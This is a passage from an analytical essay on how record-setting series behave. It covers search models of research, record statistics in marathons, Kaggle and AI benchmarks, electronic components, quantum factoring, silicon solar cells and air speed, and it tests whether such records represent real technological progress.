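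Records can also become more frequent because attempts become more varied. Krug analyses a distribution that widens as attempts accumulate. If its tail is exponential, the expected number of records after n attempts grows as the square of ln n instead of ln n. A laboratory that switches from cautious variations on a known material to wild guesses could therefore set more records, even if its average result stayed the same or fell.

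### Research as a search for the best draw

Economists studying research arrived at similar mathematics. In *A Stochastic Model of Applied Research*, Evenson and Kislev (1976) treat applied research as drawing from a distribution and keeping the best result, and basic research as shifting the distribution or finding a new one to search. They developed the idea from the history of sugarcane breeding, in which breeders grow many seedlings, select the best plants and propagate them from cuttings.

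A station in Barbados bred sugar cane from random crossings, and released ten important varieties between 1902 and 1912 but only one between 1914 and 1928. In 1929 it began a second programme, in which breeders chose the parents for particular traits. Between then and 1939, the old programme tested 13,000 seedlings for each successful variety, while the new one tested 1,800 for each of its first five successes and 2,700 for each of the next nine. Both programmes ran at the same station in the same decade, so the gap is good evidence that choosing the parents made each attempt more likely to succeed. The rise from 1,800 to 2,700 is what we would expect if breeders kept searching a single distribution.

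In the model, the expected gain from one more trial shrinks as the best yield rises. Eventually the gain is worth less than the trial costs, and research stops for good. Basic research can prevent this. If it shifts the distribution at a constant speed and the number of trials per period stays constant, technology in use eventually improves at the same speed as the distribution. Extra trials then raise the level of technology but not its long-run rate of improvement. In the Gumbel case, permanently doubling the number of trials per period gives the record a one-time increase of 0.69.

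*Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (Kortum, 1997) uses a search model to explain why US patenting and productivity growth stayed roughly constant over four decades while research employment grew sixfold. In an earlier version, *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (Kortum, 1994), an idea earns a patent only if it is better than every previous idea for the same product, so each patent is a record. When research grows at a constant percentage rate, the number of ideas rises as fast as each idea's chance of earning a patent falls, so the number of patents per year stays level. This is Yang's result again, and it holds for any continuous distribution of idea quality.

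Explaining constant productivity growth requires a stronger assumption. For a constant flow of patents to yield constant percentage growth, each patent must on average improve on the last by the same percentage, and Kortum shows that this happens only under the power law. Productivity then grows at 1/a times the growth rate of the accumulated stock of research, where a is the power law's exponent. Econometric estimates generally put 1/a below 0.1, so a is above 10. At a = 10, attempts that double every year raise the record by 7 percent a year, compared with 41 percent in the example with a = 2. With parameters in line with such estimates, industrial research would account for only 10 to 20 percent of observed productivity growth. These figures concern whole industries, and a single record category could have a heavier tail, but they are a reason not to assume that growing effort can explain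 every exponential trend.

Jones asks whether steady growth needs a power law. With a thin exponential tail, exponential growth in attempts raises the record only linearly, so its percentage growth falls towards zero. But new ideas often combine existing ones, and the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of ingredients. If each of N ingredients can be included or left out, there are 2^N recipes. Ten ingredients give about a thousand recipes, twenty about a million and forty about a trillion. With exponential draws, the best recipe scores about 6.9, 13.9 and 27.7 respectively, so each doubling of the ingredients doubles the record. So steady percentage growth in ingredients is enough to produce steady percentage growth in the record.

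This result depends on how many of the possible recipes people can evaluate. Jones assumes that researchers who add an ingredient learn the quality of every recipe it makes possible. Nobody can test a trillion recipes one by one, so the assumption fits best where theory or experience lets people dismiss most combinations untried. The economist George Akerlof reportedly compared most combinations to chicken ice cream, which a cook can reject without making it.

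The two explanations predict different flows of records. In Kortum's model, the number of valuable new ideas per year stays constant and each is a large step. In Jones's model, each idea is a small step relative to what came before, so the number of ideas must rise exponentially to sustain the same growth. Counting records can therefore help show which kind of search is under way, provided the compiler counts small improvements as carefully as large ones.

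### When effort-driven records are real progress

Records that come from more search are progress in the ordinary sense if the search yields better technology. A farmer who plants the best sugarcane gets the same yield whether breeders found the variety by insight or by testing 13,000 seedlings. Nobody plants the rejected seedlings, so it hardly matters that the typical seedling is no better than before. In the models of Evenson and Kislev, of Kortum, and of Jones, the best draw is likewise the technology in use.

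This is a good argument wherever people can copy the best result. It fails for a marathon, because one fast runner does not make the others faster. It also fails when attempts differ mainly in measurement error, as with the best of several noisy AI scores, because the next measurement will probably be lower. We know a sugarcane variety can be copied once other growers have harvested it, and a superconducting sample can be copied once another laboratory has made it and found the same transition temperature.

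The difference between more attempts and better attempts is also less clear than it is in the models. Jones treats all technologies, past and future, as draws from one fixed distribution. People could not invent the smartphone until they had telephones and semiconductors, so those earlier inventions seem to have changed what was available to search. Jones still describes this as the same search, because each discovery becomes an ingredient for later recipes.

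Progress from growing effort still differs from progress from a drifting distribution in how long it lasts and how many attempts it takes. In the doubling example with an exponential tail, the record gains 0.69 every year, but each year's gain takes twice as many attempts as the last. After ten years, the same gain takes about a thousand times as many. If the number of attempts per year then stays at that level, the record rises by 1.8 over the next decade, compared with 6.9 in the decade before. With the power law and a = 2, it grows about 2.4-fold instead of 32-fold. If the distribution drifts, however, the record keeps rising at the speed of the drift even when effort is flat. Two fields can therefore have the same record curve today but very different prospects. A forecaster who extends an effort-driven trend is also forecasting that effort will keep growing.

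### Telling more attempts from better attempts

The simplest check is to compare the number of records with ln n + 0.577, where n is the total number of attempts, including failures. It doesn't require the result of each attempt. Where attempts come in groups, as at the Olympics, Yang's formula needs only the number of contenders in each period. An excess of records rules out independent draws from one fixed distribution, but it doesn't identify the cause, which could be better attempts, more varied ones, or people copying the current best and changing it slightly. Yin and Wang found such an excess in all nine fields they studied. A count that matches the formula doesn't prove stagnation, because slow drift barely affects early records and, in a heavy-tailed field, may never noticeably change the count.

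A more direct check is whether the typical attempt improved. This requires dated results from every attempt, or from a random sample of attempts. Published results are unsuitable if researchers leave out their failures. The median can also mislead when the mix of entrants changes. If thousands of beginners join a competition, the median may fall even though every experienced entrant gets better.

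Another check is to hold the number of attempts constant by drawing 100 results at random from each year, noting the best, and averaging over many repeated draws. In the doubling example with an exponential tail, the average best of 100 stays at 5.2 every year while the record climbs. If the average best of 100 also rises, something besides the number of attempts has changed, though it may be the variety of the attempts rather than their average quality. This check needs at least 100 results from each year, and preferably many more.

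Often only each year's best result survives. Gembris, Taylor and Suter (2007), in *Evolution of Athletic Records*, use the mean and standard deviation of the yearly bests over a reference period to predict the best result of a later period, assuming nothing changes. In the German championships from 1973 to 1984, the winning time in the men's 100 metres averaged 10.35 seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.12. The best of twelve such years should be about 10.15 seconds. The actual best from 1985 to 1996 was 10.16, which is no evidence of improvement.

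A result well beyond the prediction would show that the yearly bests had changed, but not why. Gembris and colleagues point out that adding participants has the same effect as adding years. Using this method to detect better athletes therefore also means knowing the number of participants in each year. Even then, removing the effect of participation requires an assumption about the tail of the performance distribution.

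The pattern of records is of little use for distinguishing drift from a widening distribution unless the shape of the distribution's tail is known, and a list of records contains too few points to establish that shape. Berdahl and colleagues suggest that one record makes another more likely under linear drift and less likely under a widening distribution. But Wergen reports that the effect of drift depends on the tail. Under drift, one record makes another more likely if the tail is heavier than exponential and less likely if it is lighter.

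If the data include attempts that didn't set a record, they can be used to test whether the distribution of results has a heavy tail. Wergen describes a test that shuffles the results into random order, adds an artificial drift and measures whether a record in one position makes a record in the next more or less likely. By averaging over many shuffles, the test can detect a heavy tail with fewer than 64 results. It is worth running before attributing an exponential trend to growing effort, because effort produces such a trend only if the tail is suitable or the number of attempts grows enormously. The results should come from a period short enough that the distribution didn't change much, since a mixture of old and new methods can also look heavy-tailed.

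When an old method still works, researchers can replace much of this inference with an experiment. They can run a ten-year-old program as many times as they now run new ones and compare the best results. If the old program matches the current record, the extra attempts are enough to explain the record. If it falls short by more than the variation between repeated runs, the newer methods contributed something. This requires a working copy of the program, the original test and enough computing time. A similar experiment at a sugarcane station or a high-pressure laboratory would take years, so researchers there have to rely on the log of failed attempts.

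## How record series behave in sport, science and technology

Real record series rarely look like those produced by draws from a fixed distribution. Three studies show how real series differ, although the studies sometimes appear to disagree only because they measure different things. Berdahl and colleagues collected dated records from many fields, Yin and Wang collected attempts as well as records, and M'Hamdi and Jeong followed the specifications of electronic components on sale.

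| | Berdahl and colleagues | Yin and Wang | M'Hamdi and Jeong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 171 series, 5,278 records | 6.8 million solutions to about 6,700 tasks | 1.74 million component listings |
| Horizontal axis | dates | attempts | calendar years |
| What counts as an advance | any new record | any new record | a rise of more than 26 percent in the frontier |
| Results below the record | for marathons only | yes | yes |

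### Rates and rhythms by date

Berdahl and colleagues, fifteen postdoctoral researchers at the Santa Fe Institute, gave themselves 72 hours to choose a question, gather data and finish a paper. Their record series include Olympic events, hot-dog eating, Minesweeper, giant pumpkins, supercomputers and the growth rates of bacteria in a long-running evolution experiment. Each series has at least ten records.

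The average improvement per record, for a series that rises from r1 to rm over m records, is (rm/r1)^(1/m) − 1. Men have set eleven course records at the New York City Marathon since 1970, and the latest was 21 percent faster than the first, which gives 1.8 percent per record. Most sports improved slowly on this measure. Games such as cup stacking improved faster, bacteria faster still, and technology fastest.

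The measure counts records, not years, so it depends on how finely people divide their progress. World Athletics' *Ratified* lists a pole-vault record from March 2026, when Mondo Duplantis raised his own mark by one centimetre to 6.31 m, an improvement of 0.16 percent. An athlete who raises the record a centimetre at a time scores lower than one who reaches the same height in two steps. The gap between sport and technology is large, but smaller differences between fields may reflect only such habits.

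To measure clustering, Berdahl and colleagues divided the standard deviation of the waits between records by their mean. Records that arrive at random but at a constant average rate give a ratio of about 1. A higher ratio means that records come in bursts separated by long gaps. The waits between the New York men's records were 1, 2, 2, 1, 4, 1, 8, 12, 10 and 12 years, which gives a ratio of 0.84. Ratios varied widely among both sports and technologies. The most clustered technologies were giant pumpkins and tall buildings, where rare, small gains gave way to frequent, large ones. The bacteria improved at a steady pace, which Berdahl and colleagues attribute to their huge populations and to the fixed number of generations between measurements.

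The ratio does not depend on the order of the waits between records, and New York's waits clearly grew longer. A separate measure of acceleration accounts for order by plotting the cumulative number of records against time and taking the area between that curve and a straight line. Six of New York's eleven records came in the first ten years, so its score is negative. Technologies tended to have positive scores.

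Berdahl and colleagues applied the same method to the values of the records, comparing them with a straight line. A technology that grows by a constant percentage each year counts as accelerating on this measure because its values curve upwards. Gene sequencing and supercomputers followed this pattern, scoring high on the acceleration of values and close to zero on the acceleration of record-setting. The claim that technology accelerates may therefore mean only that it grows exponentially at a steady rate.

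The study also tested whether growing populations could explain the timing of records. In Yang's model, where the number of contenders grows exponentially, the waits between records eventually follow an exponential distribution. The test rejected that distribution for about 35 percent of the series at the 1 percent significance level. The other series were consistent with it, but the test has little power on a series with only nine waits. Even an exponential distribution would not show that population growth was the cause, because any memoryless process that sets records at a constant average rate produces the same distribution.

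For the series that passed, Berdahl and colleagues report implied population growth of at most 0.8 percent, and conclude that something besides population must have been at work. They don't give a unit of time. A rate of 0.8 percent implies a mean wait of 125 time units between records. It can hardly be a yearly rate, because ten records would then take over a thousand years. If the unit is a day, the population would grow eighteenfold per year, which is implausibly fast. The conclusion may still be right, but Yang's formula supports it more clearly, because it implies that a sport that sets a record every ten years would need its number of contenders to grow by about 11 percent a year.

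### What the New York record leaves out

Berdahl and colleagues report that the New York City Marathon record fell 15 percent in five years early in the race's history. This may be partly because the course changed. The race stayed inside Central Park through 1975, then moved to a course through all five boroughs in 1976. That year the men's record dropped from 2:19:27 to 2:10:10, more than a third of the total fall since 1970.

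On the five-borough course, men set seven records in 49 races between 1976 and 2026. If we treat each winning time as a draw from a fixed distribution, we expect 4.5 records, with a standard deviation of 1.7, so seven is unremarkable. But officials later found that the 1981 course was short, although the organisers still list that year's 2:08:13 as a course record. Without that one entry, the winning times of 1982, 1983 and 1988 all become records and the total rises to nine, which would be unusual for a fixed distribution.

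The number of attempts is also hard to define. The New York City Marathon had 55 finishers in 1970 and 61,146 in 2026, according to *2026 NYC Marathon is first to top 60,000 finishers* (Mile. A Minute., 2026), but very few of them could have won. Berdahl and colleagues therefore examined the hundred fastest men and the hundred fastest women in each of five major marathons. After 1983, these runners' times in New York spread out again and became slower on average, while the record barely changed.

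Berdahl and colleagues then compared every pair of years within each race, testing whether both sets of times could have come from the same distribution. The earliest years differed from the rest, while most later years were similar to one another. Berlin's times seemed to stabilize around 1998. They concluded that a fixed distribution described current marathon times well, and wondered whether efforts to run a marathon in under two hours would change it.

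This stability ended around 2017, when shoes with a stiff plate and a light, springy foam reached elite racing. *Effect of Advanced Shoe Technology on the Evolution of Road Race Times* found that the season's best times of the top 20 and top 100 runners fell significantly from 2017, and identified the shoes as one cause. *The impact of advanced footwear technology on running performance and pacing* cites an analysis of 971 elite performances from 2012 to 2021, which found a 1 percent gain in speed, or about 79 seconds over a marathon.

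Yet the New York men's record improved by only eight seconds between 2011 and 2023. The 2011 winner had beaten the previous record by 157 seconds, about twice the average gain in the 971 performances, so the whole field could improve a lot without anyone approaching the new record. A record can stand still while the field improves, or while it gets slower, as happened in the 1980s. In London, by contrast, Sabastian Sawe ran 1:59:30 in April 2026 and took 65 seconds off the world record. The next two finishers also beat the old record, according to World Athletics.

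The same people also appear repeatedly among the top performers. About 14 percent of the top hundred finishers had been in the top hundred the year before, and four athletes set 48 of the 55 records in the women's pole vault. The models treat attempts as independent draws, but a cluster of records may come from one exceptional person, in which case it will probably end when that person's career does.

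### Stasis and bursts by attempt

Yin and Wang avoid some of these problems by counting attempts. Their data cover 33 families of superconductors, 3,644 groups of related proteins, 385 AI tasks and 2,067 Kaggle competitions, along with biomedical contests, two kinds of programming contest and lap speeds on 41 Formula 1 circuits. They also include laboratory experiments in which chains of volunteers improved a wheel. The average Kaggle competition has about 2,800 submissions, while the average AI task has only 27 results. The AI results come from Papers with Code, a site that collected published work, so unpublished attempts are missing.

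In all nine fields, most attempts fell within a few long stretches without a record. One sign is that the number of attempts since the last record stayed a roughly constant fraction of all attempts so far. This pattern does not distinguish real search from luck, because when attempts are drawn from a fixed distribution, on average about half of them come after the best one.

The number of records rules out simple luck. Over n attempts, it grew faster than ln n, the prediction for a fixed distribution, but slower than n, the prediction if every attempt has the same chance of setting a record. These predictions are far apart. Over 2,800 attempts, a fixed distribution would yield about 8.5 records, while even a constant one-in-ten chance would yield 280.

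Yin and Wang also found that long waits between records, measured in attempts, tended to follow other long waits, and that periods with many records tended to continue. If records were independent, the variance of the record count could not exceed its mean. In the data, the variance grew approximately as the square of the mean, so some tasks had far more records than the average for their field and others had far fewer.

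Differences between tasks could produce part of this pattern. If half of the tasks are easy and half are hard, and the timing of past records on a task has no effect on future ones, a long wait so far still suggests that the task is hard, so the next wait will probably be long too. Record counts would also vary widely across tasks. The rule that long waits follow long waits is useful for forecasting a single series in either case, but it need not mean that one record helps to cause the next.

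AI benchmarks show the same variety on a small scale. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes continuous growth, as on the image-recognition test ImageNet, from stagnation, as on the video-clip test UCF101, and stagnation followed by a burst, as on the protein-data test PROTEINS.

### Resets and refinements

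Yin and Wang built a model to explain these regularities. Each solution has a very large number of components, each with a score between 0 and 1, and its performance is a weighted sum of those scores. With some probability, an innovator makes a radical attempt and draws a new random score for every component. Otherwise, the innovator makes an incremental attempt by copying the best solution so far and redrawing the score of one component. If the new score is higher, the solution sets a record and the next incremental attempt moves on to the next component. If not, the next incremental attempt redraws the same component.

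Consider a component that nobody has worked on since the last reset. It holds one random score, so the first redraw has a one-half chance of beating it. If that fails, the second has a one-third chance, because it must be the best of three draws, and the third has a one-quarter chance. The probability that a component resists w redraws is therefore

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × ... × w/(w + 1) = 1/(w + 1)

Half of the components improve on the first try, but one in a hundred still has not improved after 99 tries. Records can therefore come in a burst during a run of easy components and then plateau at a hard one, even if nothing about the innovators changes.

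The same formula gives the number of records. If there are only n attempts to spend, the average number spent on a component is at most 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n, or roughly ln n. So n incremental attempts yield about

n / ln n

records. That is 145 for a thousand attempts and about 72,000 for a million. If only half of the attempts are incremental, the number halves, but it grows in the same way. Radical attempts add only about as many records as a fixed distribution would. Their main contribution is to supply a fresh set of components to refine. The chance that an attempt sets a record falls from roughly one in seven after a thousand attempts to one in fourteen after a million. With a fixed distribution it would fall from one in a thousand to one in a million.

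The model also says how long a record is likely to last. If n attempts have taken place and the last Q of them failed to set a record, the chance that the next w will fail too is approximately

n/(n + w) × Q/(Q + w)

The first factor covers radical attempts and is the survival probability for a fixed distribution. The second factor covers incremental attempts. After 1,000 attempts, a record that has stood for the last 50 has a 48 percent chance of surviving the next 50, while one that has stood for the last 500 has an 87 percent chance. Under a fixed distribution, both would have a 95 percent chance, because a record's age would not affect its survival.

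There is independent evidence that both kinds of attempt exist. Miu, Gulley and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests*, analysed 14 years of contests, which Yin and Wang also use. They found 16 successful tweaks of the current best entry for every successful leap, and leaps varied much more in performance. The model also fits the contests in which open solutions led to 2.3 times as many records, since people can refine only solutions they can see.

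Another prediction is that, where solutions are secret, the current record holder's rate of setting new records should fall slowly, as 1/ln n, while everyone else's falls as 1/n. In Kaggle competitions, the record holders' rate stayed nearly constant, and other entrants' rate fell roughly as predicted. Yin and Wang attribute the gap to the record holder's access to the best solution. Skill could also explain it, because record holders are probably better than the average entrant to begin with. The comparison of open and closed contests is stronger evidence for the effect of access, because it sometimes tracks the same contest before and after solutions became visible.

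These results concern when records occur, not how large they are. Two series that both follow n/ln n could improve at very different rates in kelvin or benchmark points.

### Advances in electronic components

M'Hamdi and Jeong study the size of advances as well as their timing. They first picked 29 specifications by hand, such as the clock speed of memory chips, and counted a year as an advance if the frontier rose by more than 26 percent. Consecutive advancing years form one episode. Of 63 episodes, 49 (77.8 percent) lasted a single observed year. This share stayed between 72 and 83 percent across a range of lower and higher thresholds.

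Rare events would produce this pattern without any special mechanism, so it is not enough to show sudden jumps. In the wider sample of 204 specifications, 270 of 2,449 yearly observations (11 percent) were advances. If advances came independently at that rate, 89 percent of episodes would last only one year. The 29 chosen specifications may have advanced more often, which would lower the expected figure, but the observed 77.8 percent still gives no sign of more isolated jumps than chance would produce. M'Hamdi and Jeong write that a case for punctuated progress needs comparisons with models of smooth progress and of rare events.

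They also looked at three-year windows that began with an advance. On average, the first year supplied 79.3 percent of the total gain, measured in logarithms, whereas steady progress would put a third of the gain in each year. Choosing windows this way inflates the figure, because the first year had to clear the 26 percent threshold and the other two did not. Gaps in the data can inflate it further, since an improvement spread over several missing years all appears in the next year with enough listings.

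M'Hamdi and Jeong tested the spacing of advances directly and found no robust departure from chance. They shuffled the dates of the advances within each specification and compared the real intervals with the shuffled ones. One of the four statistics differed significantly when advances could move anywhere in the period, but none did, after correcting for the number of tests, when advances could move only within eight-year blocks. Slow changes in the rate of progress are therefore enough to explain the spacing.

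Most products sit far below this frontier. The median share of listings that reached at least three-quarters of it was 1.46 percent, and the share that reached at least half was 4.35 percent. In 179 of the 204 series, the gap between leading and median products widened over time. Products below the frontier can also change while the frontier does not. Among programmable logic chips, the typical size of the lower three-quarters of products fell by about a third a year, on average, in the nine years when the frontier did not advance. That resembles New York in the 1980s, although chip buyers may have wanted the smaller, cheaper products.

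If the wider market often moves before the frontier does, data on the market should help predict the next advance. M'Hamdi and Jeong tested this with two models, training each on earlier years and scoring it on the next. One used only four facts about the frontier's history, and the other added twenty about the surrounding products, including the number of listings, the turnover of leading manufacturers and the closest rival's distance from the frontier.

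The extra data made the forecasts worse. The measure was the probability that a model ranks a specification that advanced above one that did not, where guessing gives 0.5. It fell by 0.042 on average, and in 15 of the 19 test years. The larger model was also overconfident. When it gave an advance a 20 to 30 percent chance, the advance happened 10.7 percent of the time. One of the worst years, 2009, had only four advances, but the measure still fell on average when any single year was left out. Markets may still contain useful signs, because the data had no prices or sales, and twenty extra variables are a lot to fit to fewer than 300 advances.

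### Attempts against years

Berdahl and colleagues find that record-setting tends to accelerate in technology, while in Yin and Wang's model each attempt becomes less likely to succeed. Both can be true of one field if the number of attempts grows fast enough. For example, if attempts double every year and the total number of records after n attempts follows n/ln n, the number of records per year nearly doubles too, although the chance of a record per attempt slowly falls.

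The studies also differ on whether records cluster. Yin and Wang find clustering in all nine fields, M'Hamdi and Jeong find none that survives their stricter test, and about two-thirds of Berdahl and colleagues' series are compatible with no clustering. The resolution of the data may explain some of this. Ten records in one busy year form a burst when counted by attempt, but M'Hamdi and Jeong would count at most one advance. Conversely, a burst of attempts can bunch records in time even if every attempt has the same chance of success. A finding about bursts therefore needs to specify whether it refers to attempts or to years.

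### Reading plateaus and bursts

A plateau is weak evidence of a limit. The women's course record at the New York City Marathon stood for 22 years until 2025, when Hellen Obiri beat it by 160 seconds. The record temperature for superconductivity at ordinary pressure stood at 133 K for 33 years and then rose by 18 K. If Yin and Wang are right, a long plateau does suggest that the next record will probably not come soon. An argument for a limit needs other evidence, such as a maximum possible score or many results crowded just below the record.

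A burst of records is just as easy to misread. Yin and Wang treat the first copper-oxide superconductor, found in 1986, as an example of the radical steps in their model. Refinements followed quickly, and the record temperature for superconductivity at ordinary pressure rose by 14 K a year until 1993. A forecaster who extended that line would have expected superconductivity at room temperature by about 2005. A burst does make another record likely soon, but the faster rate may last only while easy components remain to be improved.

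Luck also makes small samples of series unreliable. In Yin and Wang's model, the standard deviation of the record count is about 1/√(ln n) of its mean, because one component that is hard to improve can take up a large share of all attempts. After 1,000 incremental attempts that is 38 percent, or 145 records give or take 55. It would be at most 8 percent if records occurred independently of one another. If two fields had identical prospects and three series from each were averaged, the averages could easily differ by 30 percent. Adding series reduces this error much more than adding attempts, provided that the series don't all depend on the same people or the same discovery. Even after a million attempts, the standard deviation is still 27 percent of the mean.

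Both samples over-represent fields that made progress. Berdahl and colleagues kept only series with at least ten records, and M'Hamdi and Jeong's wider sample included only specifications that had changed by at least 41 percent. Fields where records stopped after the second are missing from both, so neither study shows how often a plateau turns out to be permanent.

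## Testing whether a record stands for the technology

Even a carefully compiled record series shows only how the best result in one category changed. Readers usually have broader questions, such as whether flying has improved or whether solar power will keep getting cheaper. Six tests help them judge whether a record can represent the wider technology.

### Six tests and what failure looks like

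A record can stand for the technology only if users value the quantity it measures, and the prices they pay are better evidence of that than engineers' admiration. One can compare two products that differ mainly in that quantity and check whether buyers pay more for the better one. The record fails this test if most buyers choose products that are worse on that measure, as cable makers did when they replaced bismuth superconductors with yttrium ones that have a lower transition temperature. Users may also want a quantity only up to a certain level, so a record can pass this test for decades and then fail it.

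A record should not come at the expense of other qualities. This can be checked by comparing the record holder's price, weight, lifetime and reliability with those of an ordinary product from the same year. If these get worse as the record rises, part of the rise comes from sacrificing them rather than from better technology. The superconductor that reached 298 K fails this test badly because it works only as a speck squeezed between diamonds.

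The ratio of the best product to the typical one should be stable, which can be checked by dividing the record by the typical value at several dates. If the record doubles while this ratio rises by half, the typical product has improved by only a third. If the ratio stays constant, the record gives the right percentage growth for ordinary products, however far above them it is. M'Hamdi and Jeong's finding that few electronic components come near the frontier therefore does not by itself mean that the record fails this test.

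For a record to stand for the technology, the rules and the effort put into breaking it should be steady. A chart of the record should show every rule change, along with changes in money, entrants and motives. If the pace changes when the rules do, it helps to compare a narrower category in which the rules stayed the same. If the pace did not change there, the rules are the likely cause.

To represent a technology, a record should come from a task that was not chosen to produce one. One test is to have an outsider choose a new case and see whether the method still works. Another is to try an old, cheap method on the task that set the record. The record does not represent the technology if the new method works only on its inventors' examples or if old equipment can match it.

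Finally, the record should not be close to a physical limit. If the limit is 100, a rise from 90 to 95 increases the record by less than 6 percent but closes half of the remaining distance. A record flattens near its limit even while the technology improves in price, lifetime or ease of manufacture.

A record tends to overstate progress when people stage it, sacrifice other qualities for it, or put growing effort into it. It tends to understate progress when it is near a limit, or when users start to want something else, because engineers then work on something that the record doesn't measure.

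### Quantum factoring, where the record overstates progress

Factoring a number means finding the primes that multiply to give it. RSA, a widely used form of encryption, is safe only while nobody can factor numbers of about 600 digits. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor devised an algorithm that would let a large quantum computer factor numbers that large. Quantum computers compute with quantum states called qubits. The largest number a quantum computer has factored is an obvious headline measure of progress.

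The numbers reported as factored by quantum computers grew from 15 in 2001 to 143 in 2012, 56,153 in 2014, over four million in 2018 and, in 2024, numbers of more than 600 digits. But in every quantum factorisation that Gutmann and Neuhaus (2025) could find for *Replication of Quantum Factorisation Records with an 8-bit Home Computer*, the researchers had either picked a number that was easy to factor or done most of the work beforehand on an ordinary computer. To illustrate this, Gutmann and Neuhaus matched the records with a home computer from 1981, an abacus and a dog.

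The researchers behind the 600-digit results had chosen numbers whose two prime factors differ by only 2 or 6. Call the midpoint between the factors x and the distance from it to either factor d, which is then 1 or 3. The number to factor is

N = (x − d)(x + d) = x² − d²

Anyone can now find the factors by adding 9 to N and taking a square root. The sum is a perfect square if d is 3, and a perfect square plus 8 if d is 1. For example, 143 + 9 is 152, which is 12² + 8, so d is 1 and the factors are 11 and 13.

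Gutmann and Neuhaus programmed this method for the VIC-20, a home computer with a 1 MHz processor. They ran the program on an emulator, factored all ten of the published numbers, and worked out that the original machine would need about 16.5 seconds for each. Real RSA keys are not vulnerable to the method, because the software that generates them keeps the two factors far apart.

The smaller records have problems too. In 2019 researchers used an ordinary computer to reduce the factoring of a 13-digit number to a problem that three qubits could solve. Even for 15 and 21, the designers used the known factors to simplify their circuits, which cut the number of qubits from 8 (for 15) and 10 (for 21) to 2. In 2013 John Smolin, Graeme Smith and Alex Vargo showed that such a circuit could "factor" a 20,000-digit number with only two qubits. If two qubits are enough for a number of any size, the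 size of the number factored can't measure progress in the hardware.

The dog, Scribble, barked three times to give a factor of both 15 and 21, and five times to give a factor of 35, which a quantum attempt had failed to factor in 2019. The demonstration is a joke, but it is also a sensible control. Scribble's owner knew the answers in advance, as did the designers of the quantum circuits. If a dog can pass a test under those conditions, passing it is not evidence of an ability to factor.

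Gutmann and Neuhaus propose stricter rules for quantum factoring experiments. An outsider multiplies two random primes of 64 or 128 bits (about 20 or 39 digits) that are far apart, then discards the primes. The experimenters receive only the product and may not use an ordinary computer to convert it into another problem. They have to factor ten such numbers. Success would show that the quantum machine had done the factoring itself, but it would not threaten any encryption, because an ordinary computer can already factor numbers of this size.

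Under these rules there would be no records yet in the cases that Gutmann and Neuhaus reviewed. But quantum hardware could improve for years without producing a record, because factoring without shortcuts may need many reliable qubits before it works at all. The number of qubits and their error rates would be better measures of the hardware's progress. The media share the blame with the experimenters. Gutmann and Neuhaus note that the papers on 15, 21 and 35 never claimed to set records, and that the media added those claims later.

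### Silicon solar cells, where the record understates progress

A solar cell's efficiency is the share of the sunlight's energy that it turns into electricity. In April 2026 the Chinese manufacturer Longi reached 28.13 percent with a silicon cell, and a German institute confirmed the result, according to pv magazine's *Longi announces world record efficiency of 28.13% for silicon solar cell* (2026). The record was about 25 percent at the end of the 1990s, so the best silicon cell now produces only about an eighth more electricity from the same sunlight.

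Over the same period, the price per watt of solar panels fell by more than 90 percent, so a buyer now gets at least ten times as much power for the same money. Users value efficiency because a more efficient panel needs less glass, land and labour per watt, but an eighth more output can directly explain only a small part of a tenfold gain. Most of the gain had to come from other changes, such as cheaper silicon, larger factories, better production methods, or ordinary panels catching up with the best cells.

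The record cell is not far ahead of what people can buy. LONGi claims that one of its mass-produced panels reaches 25 percent efficiency, according to pv Europe's *LONGi logs two new records*. The record for a complete panel, which is always somewhat less efficient than its cells, is 26.4 percent, according to LONGi (2026).

The records for silicon solar cells show little sign of staging. Independent laboratories measure the cells, and tables of confirmed efficiencies were first published in 1993, according to ACAP, a centre whose founder leads the team that compiles the results. PV Tech's *LONGi sets new world record efficiency for silicon solar cells* reports that the record of 26.81 percent in November 2022 came from a full-size wafer of the kind used in mass production. A later record of 27.09 percent was only 0.28 percentage points higher, but its makers had also replaced photolithography,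 which uses ultraviolet light to form fine patterns, with lasers. The efficiency figure doesn't show how much such a change is worth to a factory.

The silicon record fails mainly because of a physical limit. Silicon cells can't exceed about 29.4 percent efficiency in theory, so the rise from 25 to 28.13 percent closed about 70 percent of the gap to that limit. Recent results are also close together. LONGi gives its previous record as 28.04 percent, set in January 2026, and Trina Solar announced a 28.0 percent cell a few hours before the 28.13 percent result.

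The limit applies to one category of cell, not to solar power in general. A tandem cell adds a layer of perovskite, which captures light that silicon uses poorly. pv Europe's *LONGi lifts silicon-perovskite tandem cell efficiency* gives a limit of 43 percent for this design, and a record that rose from 33.9 percent in November 2023 to 35.5 percent in 2026. Someone who followed only silicon would conclude that solar cell efficiency had little room left to rise. However, the tandem record comes from small cells, and the efficiency of an earlier design fell from 35.2 percent to 34.3 percent at a size closer to that of commercial cells.

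### Air speed, where the error changes direction

The official air speed record rose by an average of 16 mph a year until 1955 and by 129 mph a year from then until 1965, according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records*. In March 1956, a British research aircraft called the Fairey Delta 2 raised the record from 822 to 1,132 mph. At the earlier rate of 16 mph a year, that increase would have taken about 19 years.

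The rate of 129 mph a year includes the jump of 1956, because AI Impacts starts from the 1955 record. Starting from the Fairey Delta 2's own 1956 record gives about 103 mph a year, which is still much faster than the earlier rate. Citing both the 19-year jump and the rate of 129 mph a year counts the same 310 mph twice.

The conditions also changed just before the record started rising quickly. Until 1953, pilots set speed records close to the ground, where observers could time them. In 1952 Slade Nash flew as low as 100 feet, under an altitude limit of 328 feet, according to a newspaper report reproduced by This Day in Aviation. The August 1955 record was the first set at high altitude, because low flights had become too dangerous, according to Super Sabre Society's *Today in History*. The pilot flew at 40,000 feet, where thinner air causes less drag.

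Pilots continued to set records near the ground in a separate category, and those records show how speed changed under similar conditions. The table shows the official record in mph at four dates.

| Date | Any altitude | Near the ground |
|---|---|---|
| November 1945 | 606 | 606 |
| October 1953 | 755 | 755 |
| August 1961 | 1,526 | 903 |
| October 1977 | 2,193 | 988 |

Near the ground, the record rose no faster from 1953 to 1961 than from 1945 to 1953, gaining 19 mph a year in both periods. The 1961 flight stayed below 125 feet, according to This Day in Aviation, and the last figure comes from *Darryl G. Greenamyer (USA)*, an entry in the record list of FAI, the international body that certifies aviation records. The low-altitude record probably attracted less effort once the main record had moved elsewhere, so it may understate what was possible.

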